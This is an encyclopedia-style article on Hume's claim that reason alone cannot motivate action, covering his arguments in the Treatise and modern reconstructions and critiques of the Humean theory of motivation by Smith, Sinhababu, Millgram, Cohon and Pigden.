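# Hume's thesis that reason alone cannot motivate action, and its modern reconstructions

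## What does it mean to say that reason alone cannot move us to act?

The Humean theory of motivation holds that a person acts because she wants something and believes that the act will help to bring it about, and that a belief without a desire does not move anyone to act. It is named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who set out to prove in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". Philosophers still disagree about whether he was right, especially in ethics, because the answer bears on whether a judgement such as "I ought to keep my promise" can be a belief about the facts and still motivate people to keep their promises.

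"Reason" has a narrow sense in this claim. In his later *Dissertation on the Passions*, Hume defined it as "the judgment of truth and falsehood", the faculty we use to work out what is true, whether by proof, as in mathematics, or from experience. Neither Hume nor his followers deny that this faculty affects conduct. We can use it to find out which medicine works, but on Hume's view it cannot make anyone care about getting well.

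### One belief, two patients

Anna and Ben have the same infection, and both believe that a week of antibiotics will cure it. Anna takes the tablets. Ben, who does not care whether he recovers, leaves his in a drawer. The example adapts one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), in which someone judges that an antibiotic is the best cure but feels no inclination to act on that judgment. The entry uses the case to show that an ordinary factual belief does not seem to motivate by itself.

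Ben shares Anna's belief about the tablets but lacks her desire to be well. A belief represents how things are and is mistaken if they are otherwise. If the infection turns out to be viral, Anna and Ben were both wrong about the tablets. A desire disposes its owner to bring something about. Anna's desire to be well is not mistaken merely because she is ill, since it disposes her to change that. Philosophers call this contrast a difference in "direction of fit".

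Philosophers often use "desire", as PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes, for any mental state that motivates. This is much broader than the everyday word and covers wishes, aims, cares and felt urges. Anna can therefore desire health without feeling a craving for it, and she may even say, truthfully in the ordinary sense, that she does not want to take the tablets. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, accounts for such remarks by dividing desires into two kinds. Positive desires bring delight when their object comes within reach and disappointment when it moves out of reach, while aversions bring relief and anxiety. If Anna takes the tablets because she dreads the infection spreading, she still acts on a desire, since an aversion is one. But if "desire" meant no more than "whatever gets a person to act", the theory would be true by definition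 and uninformative, and some critics think it is. Sinhababu tries to avoid this objection by tying desire to effects that can be checked, such as pleasure at good news and a pull on attention.

On Sinhababu's account, a person's motivation to do something increases with the strength of her desire and with how likely she thinks the act is to satisfy it. When desires compete, she does whatever she is most motivated to do. Anna might want very much to recover and still skip a dose if she doubted that the tablets worked and hated the nausea they caused.

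Anna wants to swallow the tablets only as a means to getting well. If the doctor rings to say that the infection is viral after all, and so the tablets won't help, she will lose interest in them but still want to recover. Hume likewise observed that willing an act as a means is "only secondary", and that a person becomes indifferent to the act once she finds that it will not have the expected effect. Modern writers call a desire of this kind instrumental, and a desire for something for its own sake intrinsic. Anna's desire to be well might also be instrumental, if she wanted to recover only so that she could get back to her garden. She would then want to garden either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

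### Explaining an act and justifying it

People also use the word "reason" to speak of someone's reasons for doing something, which can be either normative or motivating. In his lecture notes *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Holton (2009) gives the example of a man standing on someone else's foot. The pain this causes is a normative reason for him to get off, one that counts in favour of doing so. His motivating reason, which explains why he stays, is that he wants to hurt the other person and believes that standing there will do it. Holton adds that the man may be drunk, which may explain why he thought standing on a foot was the best way to cause pain. The drunkenness helps explain his action, but it is not a motivating reason because it is not part of what he was trying to achieve.

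A person can have either sort of reason to do something without the other. If Anna has an undiscovered allergy to her tablets, she has a motivating reason to take them and a strong normative reason not to. Ben may have every normative reason to take his tablets but no motivating reason to do so.

Michael Smith, the theory's most influential modern defender, treats motivating reasons as states of mind. Others object, including Jonathan Dancy, who has argued that the reason that moves a person is normally something she has in view. Anna, for example, thinks about the infection and what will clear it, and hardly ever about her own desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) grants that such considerations motivate in a sense. He places them in the foreground of deliberation, while the desire and the belief cause the action from the background. In an earlier reply, *The Refined Moral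 Problem*, Smith (2023) pointed out that people sometimes act with no consideration in mind, as he does for roughly the first hour after waking. Since only the underlying psychological states are present every time someone acts, he reserves the term "motivating reasons" for them. The disagreement is partly about words, and Smith's usage is the common one in debates over the Humean theory.

The theory concerns motivating reasons, so it explains why Ben has left his tablets in the drawer but not what he or anyone else ought to want. A Humean about motivation can hold that he is wrong to leave them there or that he is not. Schroeder's *The Humean Theory of Reasons* uses the name for a different doctrine, that some psychological state of the agent, such as a desire, must explain every reason he has. Gilbert Harman held a view of this sort: someone has a normative reason to act only if acting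 on it would satisfy some desire of his. On this view, if nothing that Ben wants depends on his health, he has no reason to take the tablets. Smith accepts the Humean theory of motivation but rejects Harman's view. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, he argued that normative reasons depend on what everyone would want if fully rational. Ben would then have a reason to recover regardless of his current desires, provided that fully rational people would all want such a thing. Smith has since given up the book's argument for this position, though he still defends a version of the position.

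A desire can have anything as its object, so the theory does not imply that people are selfish or seek only pleasure. Ben might take the tablets purely to avoid infecting his neighbour's baby, and the theory would explain his action as easily as Anna's.

### From Hume to the modern theory

Over two centuries, Hume's claim about what reason cannot do became a claim about what action requires. Holton describes this as a move from the thought that beliefs are not enough to get a person to act to the thought that desires are necessary. He connects the change with developments outside philosophy. Behaviourist psychologists wanted mental terms that they could tie to observable conduct, and economists came to infer people's preferences from their choices. The second thought is stronger than the first. If Anna's belief is not enough to make her finish a course of tablets, something else must join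 it, but it takes further argument to show that this is always a desire. Holton suggests that it could instead be an intention. If Anna decided last week to finish the tablets, she may simply be carrying out her plan.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson shaped the modern theory in 1963 with "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". At that time many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. According to the abstract of *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not pick out a cause of his kneeling. According to Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson claimed that the primary reason for an action is always a suitably related pair, a belief and a "pro-attitude" (his broad word for desires and their relatives), and that this pair causes the action. The causal claim matters because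 someone can have such a pair and still act for another reason. Anna may want to be well and believe that the tablets will help, yet swallow this morning's tablet only to stop her mother nagging. Her desire to be well and her belief about the tablets do not explain what she did, because they did not cause it.

Thomas Nagel challenged the Humean picture in 1970 by asking whether the mere belief that one will want something tomorrow could make it reasonable to prepare for it today, without the help of a present desire. Smith defended the Humean side in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (*Mind*, 1987) and then in *The Moral Problem*. Most later writers discuss his formula. As Gibbons (2009) reports it in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, a motivating reason for an agent to φ consists of a desire of hers to ψ and a belief that if she were to φ she would ψ, where the two are "appropriately related".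 The formula describes Anna if φ is taking the tablets and ψ is getting well. Smith adds that the belief and the desire are, in Hume's phrase, "distinct existences".

### Three claims under one name

Writers who say that they accept or reject "the Humean theory" often have different things in mind. It helps to separate three claims:

- The necessity claim: no one has any motivation to act without a desire.
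- The separability claim: beliefs and desires are distinct states, so that having any given belief never guarantees having any given desire.
- The generation claim: reasoning from beliefs alone cannot produce a new intrinsic desire.

The example of the patients shows how one can accept the necessity claim and reject the others. Suppose Ben talks to a friend, comes to believe that he ought to get treatment for his own good, and takes the tablets. Everyone in the debate can accept this story, but they disagree about what happened in Ben between forming the belief and taking the tablets.

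Sinhababu would accept all three claims. On his view, Ben must already have wanted something that treatment would serve, perhaps to see his daughter grow up or to stay out of hospital, and the conversation worked by showing him the connection. The generation claim corresponds to Sinhababu's principle "Desire Out? Desire In!", according to which reasoning can change a desire only if its premises include a desire. In a later restatement, he says that reasoning creates a desire for some means M when it combines a desire for an end E with a belief that M would make E more likely, and that it removes the desire for M only by breaking up such a combination. The doctor's phone call removed Anna's interest in the tablets in this way.

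Smith accepts necessity and separability but not the generation claim. He thinks that to judge that treatment is good is roughly to believe that one would want it if one were fully rational, and that a rational person who believes this will come to want it. So reflection might give Ben a desire that served nothing he wanted before. The belief doesn't guarantee the desire, because Ben could hold it and stay indifferent if he were less than rational. Sinhababu thinks that a theory without the generation claim has lost what was distinctive in Hume, since "reason seems to be passion's master rather than its slave".

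Some followers of John McDowell, including Margaret Little, reject separability. They argue that certain moral beliefs, those that belong to a full understanding of how to live, necessarily bring the matching motivation with them. Applied to Ben's case, this would mean that he could not see his situation rightly, in light of everything that matters in a life, and remain indifferent to treatment. He would still have a desire when he took the tablets, so the necessity claim would survive. A closely related position posits "besires", single states that are both belief-like and desire-like. Whether a besire theorist denies the necessity claim depends on whether a besire counts as a desire, which is largely a matter of classification.

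Other anti-Humeans reject the necessity claim. For them, Ben's belief that he ought to get treatment can move him directly, without an accompanying desire. Besides Nagel and McDowell, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Mark Platts, David McNaughton, Dancy, Thomas Scanlon and Russ Shafer-Landau among the philosophers who have rejected the Humean picture, either because they think moral belief moves people directly or because they think it first produces a desire. It also cautiously describes the Humean view as still dominant.

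The first story about Anna and Ben, in which his tablets stay in the drawer, does not show which of these camps is right, because it mentions only one belief that they share. If beliefs could move people, we might expect people with the same beliefs to act alike, but Shafer-Landau replies to arguments of this kind that the difference may lie in some other belief, or in a competing motive that wins out. Perhaps Anna believes that she ought to look after her health and Ben does not. The original antibiotic example allows for this, since its patient takes the medicine if she desires a cure "or judges that she ought to treat the infection for her own good". Humeans and anti-Humeans disagree about whether that judgement can move her without the help of a desire.

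They also disagree about what kind of claim the theory is. Some Humeans regard it as a conceptual truth, so that nothing could count as an agent without acting on desires. Gibbons thinks it is more naturally read as a claim about which mental steps from belief to action are reasonable. Sinhababu defends it only as a truth about the actions human psychology can produce, and he allows that there could be non-human agents whose moral beliefs move them without any desire.

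## What did Hume argue in the Treatise?

Hume defends his thesis in ten paragraphs of the *Treatise*. He begins with a view he says is common among philosophers and ordinary people, that passion and reason are in combat and we are virtuous only so far as reason wins. By "passion" he means desires, aversions and emotions. The view goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, as G. J. Mattey notes in his commentary on these paragraphs, and the Stoics were its most prominent champions. Hume rejects this view and sets out to prove that reason alone never moves the will and that it never opposes a passion in directing the will.

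He gives three arguments in paragraphs two to five. In the remaining paragraphs he explains why people call some passions unreasonable, and why they think they feel reason opposing desire.

### Reason's two jobs

Hume starts with two ways reason discovers truth. "Demonstration", or proof, compares ideas with one another. "Probability", or learning from experience, shows how things in the world are related, above all which things cause which. He then asks whether either ever gives anyone an impulse to act.

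Hume argues that demonstration deals only with ideas, whereas action changes something real. Mathematics is useful to engineers and merchants, but only because they already have some purpose. Hume's merchant adds up his accounts with another man to learn what single sum will have the same effect, in paying his debt or going to market, as all the separate items together. The arithmetic affects his conduct only by helping him reach a conclusion about causes and effects.

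Causal reasoning bears more directly on action, but Hume thinks that it too depends on feeling. When we expect pain or pleasure from an object, we feel an aversion to it or a "propensity" towards it. This feeling extends to whatever might bring the object about or keep it away, and we use causal reasoning to find out what those things are. Our conclusions affect what we do, but the impulse to act, Hume says, "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". If we were indifferent to both a cause and its effect, he adds, learning that one produces the other could never concern us.

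In steps, the argument runs:

1. All reasoning either compares ideas or traces relations, chiefly causal ones, among things we know from experience.
2. Comparing ideas never produces an action by itself.
3. Tracing causes never produces an action by itself.
4. So reason alone never produces an action or a volition (an act of will).

Anyone who thinks people can reason their way to a decision will object to step 1. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, asks why practical reasoning, which ends in an intention or a desire, should not be a third kind of reasoning alongside the two Hume lists. Nobody who needed convincing of the conclusion would accept a list that omits practical reasoning, so Millgram thinks the argument begs the question.

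One way to defend Hume is to treat step 1 as a report of what we find when we watch people reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* calls the argument largely empirical. On this reading, a critic has to produce a case in which reasoning alone moved someone who was indifferent to everything it concerned. Critics think such cases are common. An apparent example is a woman who keeps a tedious promise only because she judges that she ought to. Hume can answer that a quiet desire moved her and she mistook it for reason, but the observations then depend on that answer and can't be used to support it.

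Millgram has a different explanation of why Hume found his list so natural. In the *Treatise*, thoughts are something like mental pictures, which represent things by resembling the originals that caused them. One can do little with such pictures beyond comparing their features or tracing how one leads to another, and these are the two kinds of reasoning on Hume's list. But philosophers have long since given up this theory of thought, and Millgram concludes that modern Humeans cannot use an argument that depends on it.

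Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, has also argued that the question of what reason can do must come first. In *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Russell explains that she separates two doubts. The first is whether reason offers any guidance about what to do, beyond finding means to ends we already have. The second is whether such guidance, if it existed, could move anyone. Korsgaard thinks the second doubt has no force independent of the first. A rational person who follows a sound proof believes its conclusion, and we do not look for an extra mechanism to explain why. Likewise, if there were good reasons to act that did not depend on her desires, they would move her in so far as she was rational. Grief, rage or illness might prevent her from responding, but that would not show that the reasons did not exist.

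Russell replies that Korsgaard's comparison between belief and action is weakest where she most needs it. Believing a conclusion involves no movement, but a voluntary action sets a body in motion, and saying that rational people are moved by their reasons does not explain how. Russell is right that Kantians need to explain this, but the lack of an explanation does not establish Hume's conclusion that reason alone can *never* produce an action.

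Hume holds that the expectation of pain causes aversion. That expectation is itself a belief, often one we reach by reasoning, so scholars disagree about whether he allowed that some beliefs can produce desires.

### Stopping an action

In the fourth paragraph Hume moves from starting an action to preventing one. Suppose that Anna, whose antibiotics make her sick, wants to skip tonight's dose but takes it after reflecting that the infection may come back. Most people would say that her reason overcame her dislike of nausea. Hume thinks that this cannot be right:

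1. Only a contrary impulse can stop or slow the impulse of a passion.
2. That contrary impulse, if it had acted alone, would have produced a volition.
3. Reason alone cannot produce a volition.
4. So reason alone cannot oppose a passion.

What held Anna to the dose was her desire to be well. Her reflection showed that desire where to push.

Although step 3 is the conclusion of the survey of reason's two jobs, the argument adds something by targeting a view that many of Hume's predecessors held, that reason can restrain an action but cannot start one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the argument a corollary, and a reader who thinks that the survey begs the question will think so of this argument too. Radcliffe and McCarty, who defend Hume's scepticism about reason's power to motivate, point out that Descartes, Malebranche, Cudworth and Clarke never argued that reason by itself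 moves people to act. Spinoza did think so, but he took reason in that role to be an affective state. According to Radcliffe's *Hume, Passion, and Action* (2018), however, most of the thinkers to whom Hume was responding insisted that passions lead us to pursue harmful things unless reason regulates them. Hume's first two steps rule out giving reason the power to restrain an action without the power to start one.

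According to Mattey, Locke thought that present uneasiness generally determines the will, but that we can suspend its effect when reasoning shows that relieving it would lead to greater uneasiness later. Hume seems to have this view in mind when he denies that reason could ever "keep the mind in suspence a moment".

Radcliffe and McCarty go further and say that this is Hume's better argument. Their version focuses on reason's inability to generate force against a contrary desire, so it does not depend on a complete list of the things reason does. A critic might object that judgements about what we ought to do have an impulsive force of their own, or that rational agents do not act on the strength of impulses at all, so reason does not need one. They answer that both objections have unsatisfying consequences.

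The claim that rational agents do not act on the strongest impulse is the more serious threat because it challenges step 1. Hume assumes without argument that the mind is a place where forces push against each other. A judge who refuses to hear her brother's case may feel family loyalty as strongly as ever. She would say that she has ruled out acting on it, and that asking which impulse was stronger misdescribes what she did. Hume could reply that she must care about fairness or she would not have ruled it out. That may well be true, but even if her refusal depends on caring about fairness, it doesn't follow that the refusal was a push in the opposite direction.

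Although Hume denies that reason can oppose a passion, he still gives reason a great deal of influence, because it can end a passion by correcting the belief behind it. If you convince me that a fruit I long for tastes foul, my longing stops. Hume does not count this as a combat, because the passion gives way "without any opposition" once the belief is gone.

Millgram notices that Hume's reasoning also works in reverse. Anything that could produce an action on its own could also hold back an opposing passion. So anyone who showed independently that reason cannot resist a passion would also have shown that it cannot produce an action on its own.

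### "Ought only to be"

The fourth paragraph ends with the best-known sentence in the *Treatise*: "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Hume adds that reason can never claim any role except to serve and obey them. The word "ought" is puzzling, because there seems to be no point in saying that reason should serve the passions if it cannot do anything else.

Mattey suggests that Hume means we ought only to *consider* reason a slave, since its sole function is to draw inferences. This makes the sentence consistent but adds a word that Hume did not write. Another reading takes his "ought" as a retort to the view he is attacking. Wright (2012), in *Motivation*, describes that view as holding that we "ought to oppose" our passions through reason, and Hume's opening paragraph reports that every rational creature supposedly has this duty. On this reading, the moralists set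 reason the task of mastering the passions, and Hume replies that serving them is the only task it can have. This reading fits the context best and leaves his words as they are. Hume could also have meant the sentence as advice, but he does not argue that we live better when reason serves the passions, and on his view we cannot live any other way.

Millgram thinks that readers also misunderstand the word "slave". On Millgram's reading, reason supplies information, and nothing requires the passions to respond to it in a particular way. Many readers instead take Hume to mean that reason works out the means to our ends and that we are then irrational if we don't want those means. But reason would then be giving the passions orders, which doesn't fit the role of a slave.

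### Passions as "original existences"

Hume admits that his opinion "may appear somewhat extraordinary" and offers to confirm it. The fifth paragraph relies on a distinction from the start of the *Treatise* between impressions and ideas. Impressions are the lively perceptions we have when we see a colour, feel a pain or lose our temper. Ideas are the fainter copies of impressions that we think with, and they represent the things they copy. Passions are impressions. When I am angry, Hume writes, I refer to another object no more than when I am "thirsty, or sick, or more than five foot high". The argument is short:

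1. A passion is an "original existence". It copies nothing and so represents nothing.
2. Only something that represents an object, and disagrees with it, can contradict truth or reason.
3. So a passion cannot contradict truth or reason.

Cohon and Owen (1997), in *Hume on representation, reason and motivation*, called this the Representation Argument, and the name is still used. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it differs in kind from the survey of reason's operations. Here Hume argues from what reason is for, and says nothing about impulses or what we observe when people act. Reason gets us to accept an opinion by endorsing it and to drop an opinion by contradicting it, but a passion contains nothing that reason could endorse or contradict. Later in the *Treatise* he extends the point to volitions and actions, and uses it against philosophers who derive morality from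 reason.

Hume is arguing against a view that Radcliffe attributes to most of his opponents, that passions are representations of good and evil, which can be false. If my fear of a dog represents the dog as an evil, my fear is false when the dog is harmless, and reason can correct it just as it corrects a false belief. Hume's first premise would rule out this kind of correction.

Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that reason cannot produce or remove a passion *by contradicting it*, which is weaker than Hume's main thesis. Reasoning might still cause a passion in some other way, and to rule that out, Hume has to return to his claim that reason supplies no impulse.

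The usual objection is that the first premise is plainly false. People are angry at someone about something, and it is hard to see how a state could be about a person and yet refer to nothing. Hume himself gives passions objects elsewhere. In his account of pride, he distinguishes the idea that excites the passion from the idea to which the passion directs its view. A man may be proud because of his house, but the object of his pride is himself. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* cites this distinction in discussing the "original existence" passage. Annette Baier, a sympathetic reader of Hume, therefore called the fifth paragraph "very silly". Cottrell (2021) remarks in *Representation and Copying in Hume's Treatise and Later Works* that even Hume's comparison with thirst seems badly chosen, because thirst arguably does refer to the drink that would quench it.

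Cottrell thinks Baier was wrong to see a contradiction. He sides with Don Garrett, Karl Schafer and Cass Weller, who hold that for Hume a passion has an object only through a related idea. On the causal version of this view, my idea of a dog represents the dog and produces my fear, which itself represents nothing. With pride, the feeling comes first and turns the mind to an idea of oneself. For Weller the tie is closer. Having a passion partly consists in having a belief attached to it, and the passion gets its object from that belief. Radcliffe also rejects the charge that Hume overlooked the objects of emotions, and the review of her *Hume, Passion, and Action* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praises her for refuting it. Hsueh Qu, however, has argued that passions, as Hume understands them, are directed at their objects in their own right.

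The related-idea reply makes Hume consistent, but it is less clear that it makes him right. Without the idea of the neighbour, my anger at my neighbour is only heat and agitation that could just as well accompany anger at a politician. If the passion is only that feeling, it represents nothing, but it no longer explains why I shout over my neighbour's fence. If the passion includes the idea, it explains the shouting but contains something that can be false.

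Two other difficulties concern the step from "not a copy" to "represents nothing". Mattey observes that the sight of a red wall is as much an original impression as anger is. By the same reasoning, it too should represent nothing, so it is hard to explain how our ideas, which copy such impressions, represent walls. Cottrell reads Cohon and Owen as accepting that no impression represents anything for Hume, although Hume sometimes writes as if sensations do.

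Cottrell's own difficulty comes from Hume's account of sympathy. When I see that a friend is grieving, I form an idea of her grief, and Hume says this idea can become so lively that it turns into grief of my own. The earlier idea causes my grief and closely resembles it, which seems to be all Hume requires of a copy. So some passions are copies. If copying were enough for representing, my sympathetic grief would represent hers, contrary to the first premise. If copying is not enough, Hume needs another explanation of why ideas represent and passions do not.

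The argument can survive in a weaker form even if passions do represent things. To contradict a truth, a state must present something as being so. A desire for rain tomorrow is about rain but does not present it as something that will happen. Modern Humeans rebuild the argument in this way, using the idea of direction of fit. This works well for desires but is less convincing for fear, since fear of a dog does seem to present the dog as dangerous. Millgram asks why one state could not both answer to the facts and move us to act, as emotions appear to.

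Hume did not keep the argument in his later work. Cottrell finds no trace of it in the *Dissertation on the Passions* or the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, where Hume recast these parts of the *Treatise*. The *Dissertation* has a compressed version of the survey of reason's two functions. The *Enquiry* has a similar survey and adds a new argument, that if we keep asking why someone wants something, the answers must come to an end. Millgram conjectures that Hume dropped the original argument because he had withdrawn, in an appendix to the *Treatise*, his claim that ideas of the same object can differ only in liveliness. Millgram thinks this claim had obliged Hume to treat passions as representing nothing.

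### The scratched finger

In the sixth paragraph, Hume explains what people can mean when they call a fear groundless or a desire foolish. A passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a child dreads a ghost. Or we may act on a passion by choosing means that won't achieve its end, because we have misjudged causes. In both cases, he says, the judgement is, strictly speaking, unreasonable, not the passion. If we make neither mistake, reason "can neither justify nor condemn" the passion.

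Hume says that he could prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. It would not be contrary to reason either, he says, to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer what he acknowledges to be his own lesser good to his greater. He compares a trivial pleasure that is desired more than a great one to a one-pound weight that lifts a hundred pounds because of its position on a lever.

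Hume means that someone could prefer to let the world perish without holding any false belief or making any error about means. He does not think reason supports this preference, and he does not imply that acting on it would be all right. We could still call such a person monstrous, because Hume thinks we condemn cruelty through feelings of disapproval. He also isn't claiming that people are like this, since he counts benevolence and kindness to children among our natural instincts.

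Whether Hume is right depends on whether his two cases are the only ones. Michael Smith, in *Reason and Desire*, describes the procedure as listing the ways we may criticise someone for his desires and hoping that the list is complete. Smith notes that Hume's examples all depend on failures of theoretical reason, that is, mistakes about what is true. Korsgaard thinks the list omits one kind of failure, which she calls "true irrationality". An example would be a man who wants to recover, knows that the tablets in his drawer would cure him, and has no stronger conflicting desire, but doesn't take them. He has made no mistake about the facts. On Russell's account of her view, Hume can only say that the man doesn't really want to recover or that he wants something else more.

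Hume never says whether failing to take the known means to one's end is contrary to reason, and such a failure is not among his extreme examples. He says that we lose interest in a means once we see that it won't work, but Millgram points to a later passage in the *Treatise* where Hume allows that people who have already set out often still want to finish. If so, the link between desiring an end and desiring the means is a psychological regularity with exceptions. Korsgaard and Hume could then agree about what the man with the tablets does and disagree only about whether to call it irrational.

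### Calm passions

In the eighth paragraph, Hume explains why reason seems to be in charge when we hold back from something tempting after cool reflection. Reasoning usually produces no noticeable feeling, and neither do some desires, which "are more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling". Because the two feel alike, people who do not look closely mistake the quiet desire that restrains them for a conclusion of reason.

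Hume counts as calm passions both certain instincts, such as benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children, and a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. Violent passions are those we feel strongly, such as the fear that seizes us when serious harm is close. The same passion can be calm at one time and violent at another. Resentment, for example, may be a settled attitude for years and then flare up after a fresh injury. In the *Dissertation*, Hume says that when we say a man works hard at his profession "from reason", we mean that he has a calm desire for riches, and that a man who is just "from reason" has a calm regard for the public good or for his own character.

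For Hume, a calm passion need not be a weak one. Radcliffe argues that he uses calmness and violence to describe how vividly we feel a passion, not how strongly it moves us, although she acknowledges that other readers disagree. If she is right, we can act on a desire we hardly notice despite a competing one that makes us shake. Hume calls the habit of doing so "strength of mind". He complains that other philosophers have explained the will entirely by the greatest good in view or entirely by present uneasiness. He points out that people often knowingly act against their interest and often master a violent passion to pursue it, so both calm and violent passions must operate on the will. Which of them prevails depends on the person's character and present mood, and even the strongest mind sometimes gives way to a violent passion.

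This account is meant to explain the case of the woman who keeps her tedious promise because she judges that she ought to. Hume would say that a calm regard for her word moved her. But we are supposed to know a calm passion mainly by its effects, and the effect here is the same action that his opponents attribute to reason. If Hume may posit an unfelt desire whenever someone appears to act on a judgement, no case could count against his thesis.

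But Hume has evidence beyond the action itself. In the *Dissertation* he says that these calm motives become violent when their objects come near, or gain some other advantage from our situation or temper. The woman who calmly keeps her promises may feel intense shame when she is about to break one, whereas a conclusion in arithmetic never stirs such feeling as we approach it. This is some evidence that a passion was there all along. An opponent can still say that her judgement caused the shame, and nothing in Hume's ten paragraphs rules this out.

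## Did Hume hold the theory that now bears his name?

Hume's thesis is about reason, a faculty, whereas the modern theory is about beliefs, which are states of mind. The two are equivalent only if every belief is a product of reason and can do no more than reason can. Sandis reports in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* that almost all critics take "reason" in Hume to mean belief. He thinks they are wrong, and several other scholars have come to doubt that Hume held the Humean theory.

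The label is fairly recent. Millgram recalls that when the philosopher Aurel Kolnai attacked the view that we reason only about means to ends we already desire, he called it Aristotle's. By 1987 Smith could call his own theory "Humean" in an article that does not discuss Hume.

### Two readings of the slave sentence

Suppose Clara has never eaten a mango. She smells one at a market stall, remembers how much she has enjoyed fruit that smelled like it, concludes that she would enjoy this one, and then wants it. What did reason contribute to her desire?

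On the traditional reading, Hume thinks that the conclusions we reach by reasoning are as unable to motivate us as the reasoning itself. *Hume's Theory of Motivation* interprets Hume this way, attributing to him the view that reason always needs the help of "some separate, and separately identifiable desire-factor". On this reading, when he calls reason the slave of the passions, he means that no belief moves anyone to act without a desire.

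Rachel Cohon reads Hume's thesis as a claim about reasoning, the activity of comparing ideas and tracing causes. On her reading, this activity does not move a person to act, but the belief it produces might. Radcliffe (2008), in *Reason, Morality, and Hume's "Active Principles"*, says that Cohon's Hume denies that reason alone motivates but allows that both beliefs and passions do.

The readings differ partly because Hume used the word "reason" loosely. Pigden, in *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, finds evidence for three senses. Reason may be everything in us that forms beliefs, or only our power to infer new beliefs, or only our power to infer them from ideas as opposed to impressions. A claim about reason applies to all beliefs only in the widest sense, because Hume does not think we reason our way to every belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he thinks some come straight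 from the senses, as when someone sees that a mango is yellow, and others come from sympathy.

The traditional reading still has good support in Hume's main argument, where he writes that it can never concern us "to know" that one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both. Knowing is a state, so he seems to think that both the process of reasoning and its results are inert. In the third book of the *Treatise* he adds that a judgement may cause an action "obliquely", when it "concurs with a passion". But the remark about indifference applies only to causes and effects we don't care about, and Clara's belief is about a pleasure.

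### How a believed pleasure leads to a desire

Near the start of the *Treatise*, in a passage Cohon relies on, Hume explains how desires arise without mentioning any earlier desire. We feel a pleasure or a pain, and the mind keeps an idea of it. When that idea comes back, it "produces the new impressions of desire and aversion, hope and fear".

Hume returns to the subject later in the first book, in *Of the influence of belief*. He calls the perception of pain and pleasure "the chief spring and moving principle" of all the mind's actions, and asks when a mere idea of them can move us. If only present feelings could move us, we would foresee disasters but have no impulse to avoid them. If every idea could, we would never have a moment's peace, because we are always imagining good and bad things. Hume thinks nature has taken a middle course, in which ideas of things we believe exist, or will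 exist, affect us as the things themselves would, though less strongly. Belief raises an idea almost to the level of an impression and gives it "a like influence on the passions". Hume adds that this shows how our reasoning about causes can act on the will.

This matches what happened to Clara. She reasoned about causes and came to believe the mango would give her pleasure, and that belief made her want it. Sandis also quotes Hume's remark in the appendix to the *Treatise* that the feeling which distinguishes belief from imagination makes ideas "the governing principles of all our actions".

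Sympathy is another case, and Millgram cites it as the clearest example in Hume of a passion that responds to reasoning other than reasoning about means. Seeing the instruments laid out for a stranger's operation can make me share her fear, even if I wanted nothing for her beforehand.

Hume thinks some desires, such as hunger, lust and the wish for our friends to prosper, are instincts that do not begin with a thought of pleasure. They produce pleasure when we satisfy them. So beliefs about pleasure are at most one source of desire among several.

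If belief alone could produce even one desire, that would cause trouble for the traditional reading. Suppose a man believes that selling his house will avert his ruin, and this belief alone makes him want to sell it. That desire, together with a belief about how to find a buyer, then makes him call an agent. In *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?*, Pigden compares the causes of an action to a family tree, in which the first belief is the action's grandmother rather than its mother. The action would have begun entirely from beliefs, so reason would not be impotent. Pigden concludes that Hume needs to claim both that every action requires a desire and that beliefs derived from reason cannot create new desires except by serving existing ones.

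Hume seems unable to prove that a belief cannot produce a desire by itself, because he holds that, for all we can tell in advance, anything may cause anything. Cohon and Sandis both press this objection. Pigden answers that Hume is describing how human minds actually work, and can grant that a belief producing a desire by itself is conceivable. This makes Hume consistent, but it also means that experience could refute his claim, and his own account of how beliefs about pleasure affect us looks like the sort of evidence that would.

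### Does the belief rely on an older desire?

The usual reply is that Clara's belief would not have motivated her if she had not already wanted to enjoy herself. Pogge (2007) gave this reply on a website where philosophers answer questions from the public. Asked whether a belief that something will be pleasant is motivating in itself, he said it can motivate you only if you desire the pleasure.

Pigden develops the reply on Hume's behalf. A belief can serve an existing desire by being about a means to its object, or about something that would count as its object. If I want a good time tonight and decide that seeing a certain film would be one, I come to want to see the film, though seeing it is part of the good time and not a means to it. Clara's belief would work in the same way with a standing desire for pleasure. Pigden finds such a desire in what Hume calls the "general appetite to good,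 and aversion to evil", one of the calm passions. In his example of saving for old age, the belief that I will badly want money at seventy does not move me now unless I now care how I will fare then.

Hume does mention this appetite, so the reply has some basis in the text. But he mentions it in neither of the passages that explain how ideas of pleasure and pain lead to desire, and it fits the earlier one badly. On that passage's account, a child who burns her hand feels pain, keeps an idea of it, and feels aversion when the idea returns. If the idea could work only on an aversion to pain that she already had, Hume should have started with that aversion. A defender can say that it is inborn, like hunger. Hume could have said so, but in the passage he derives aversion from the idea.

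Even so, something about Clara must explain why her belief had the effect it did, since a creature that did not care for pleasure could hold the same belief and walk past the stall. The dispute is about whether that something is a desire. Pigden distinguishes desires from dispositions to acquire them. Someone with a taste for chocolate tends to want a bar when she sees one, but she does not usually have the goal of eating a certain amount each day. Kindness to children and curiosity are often dispositions of this kind too, and Pigden doubts that Hume realised he was calling both kinds of thing passions.

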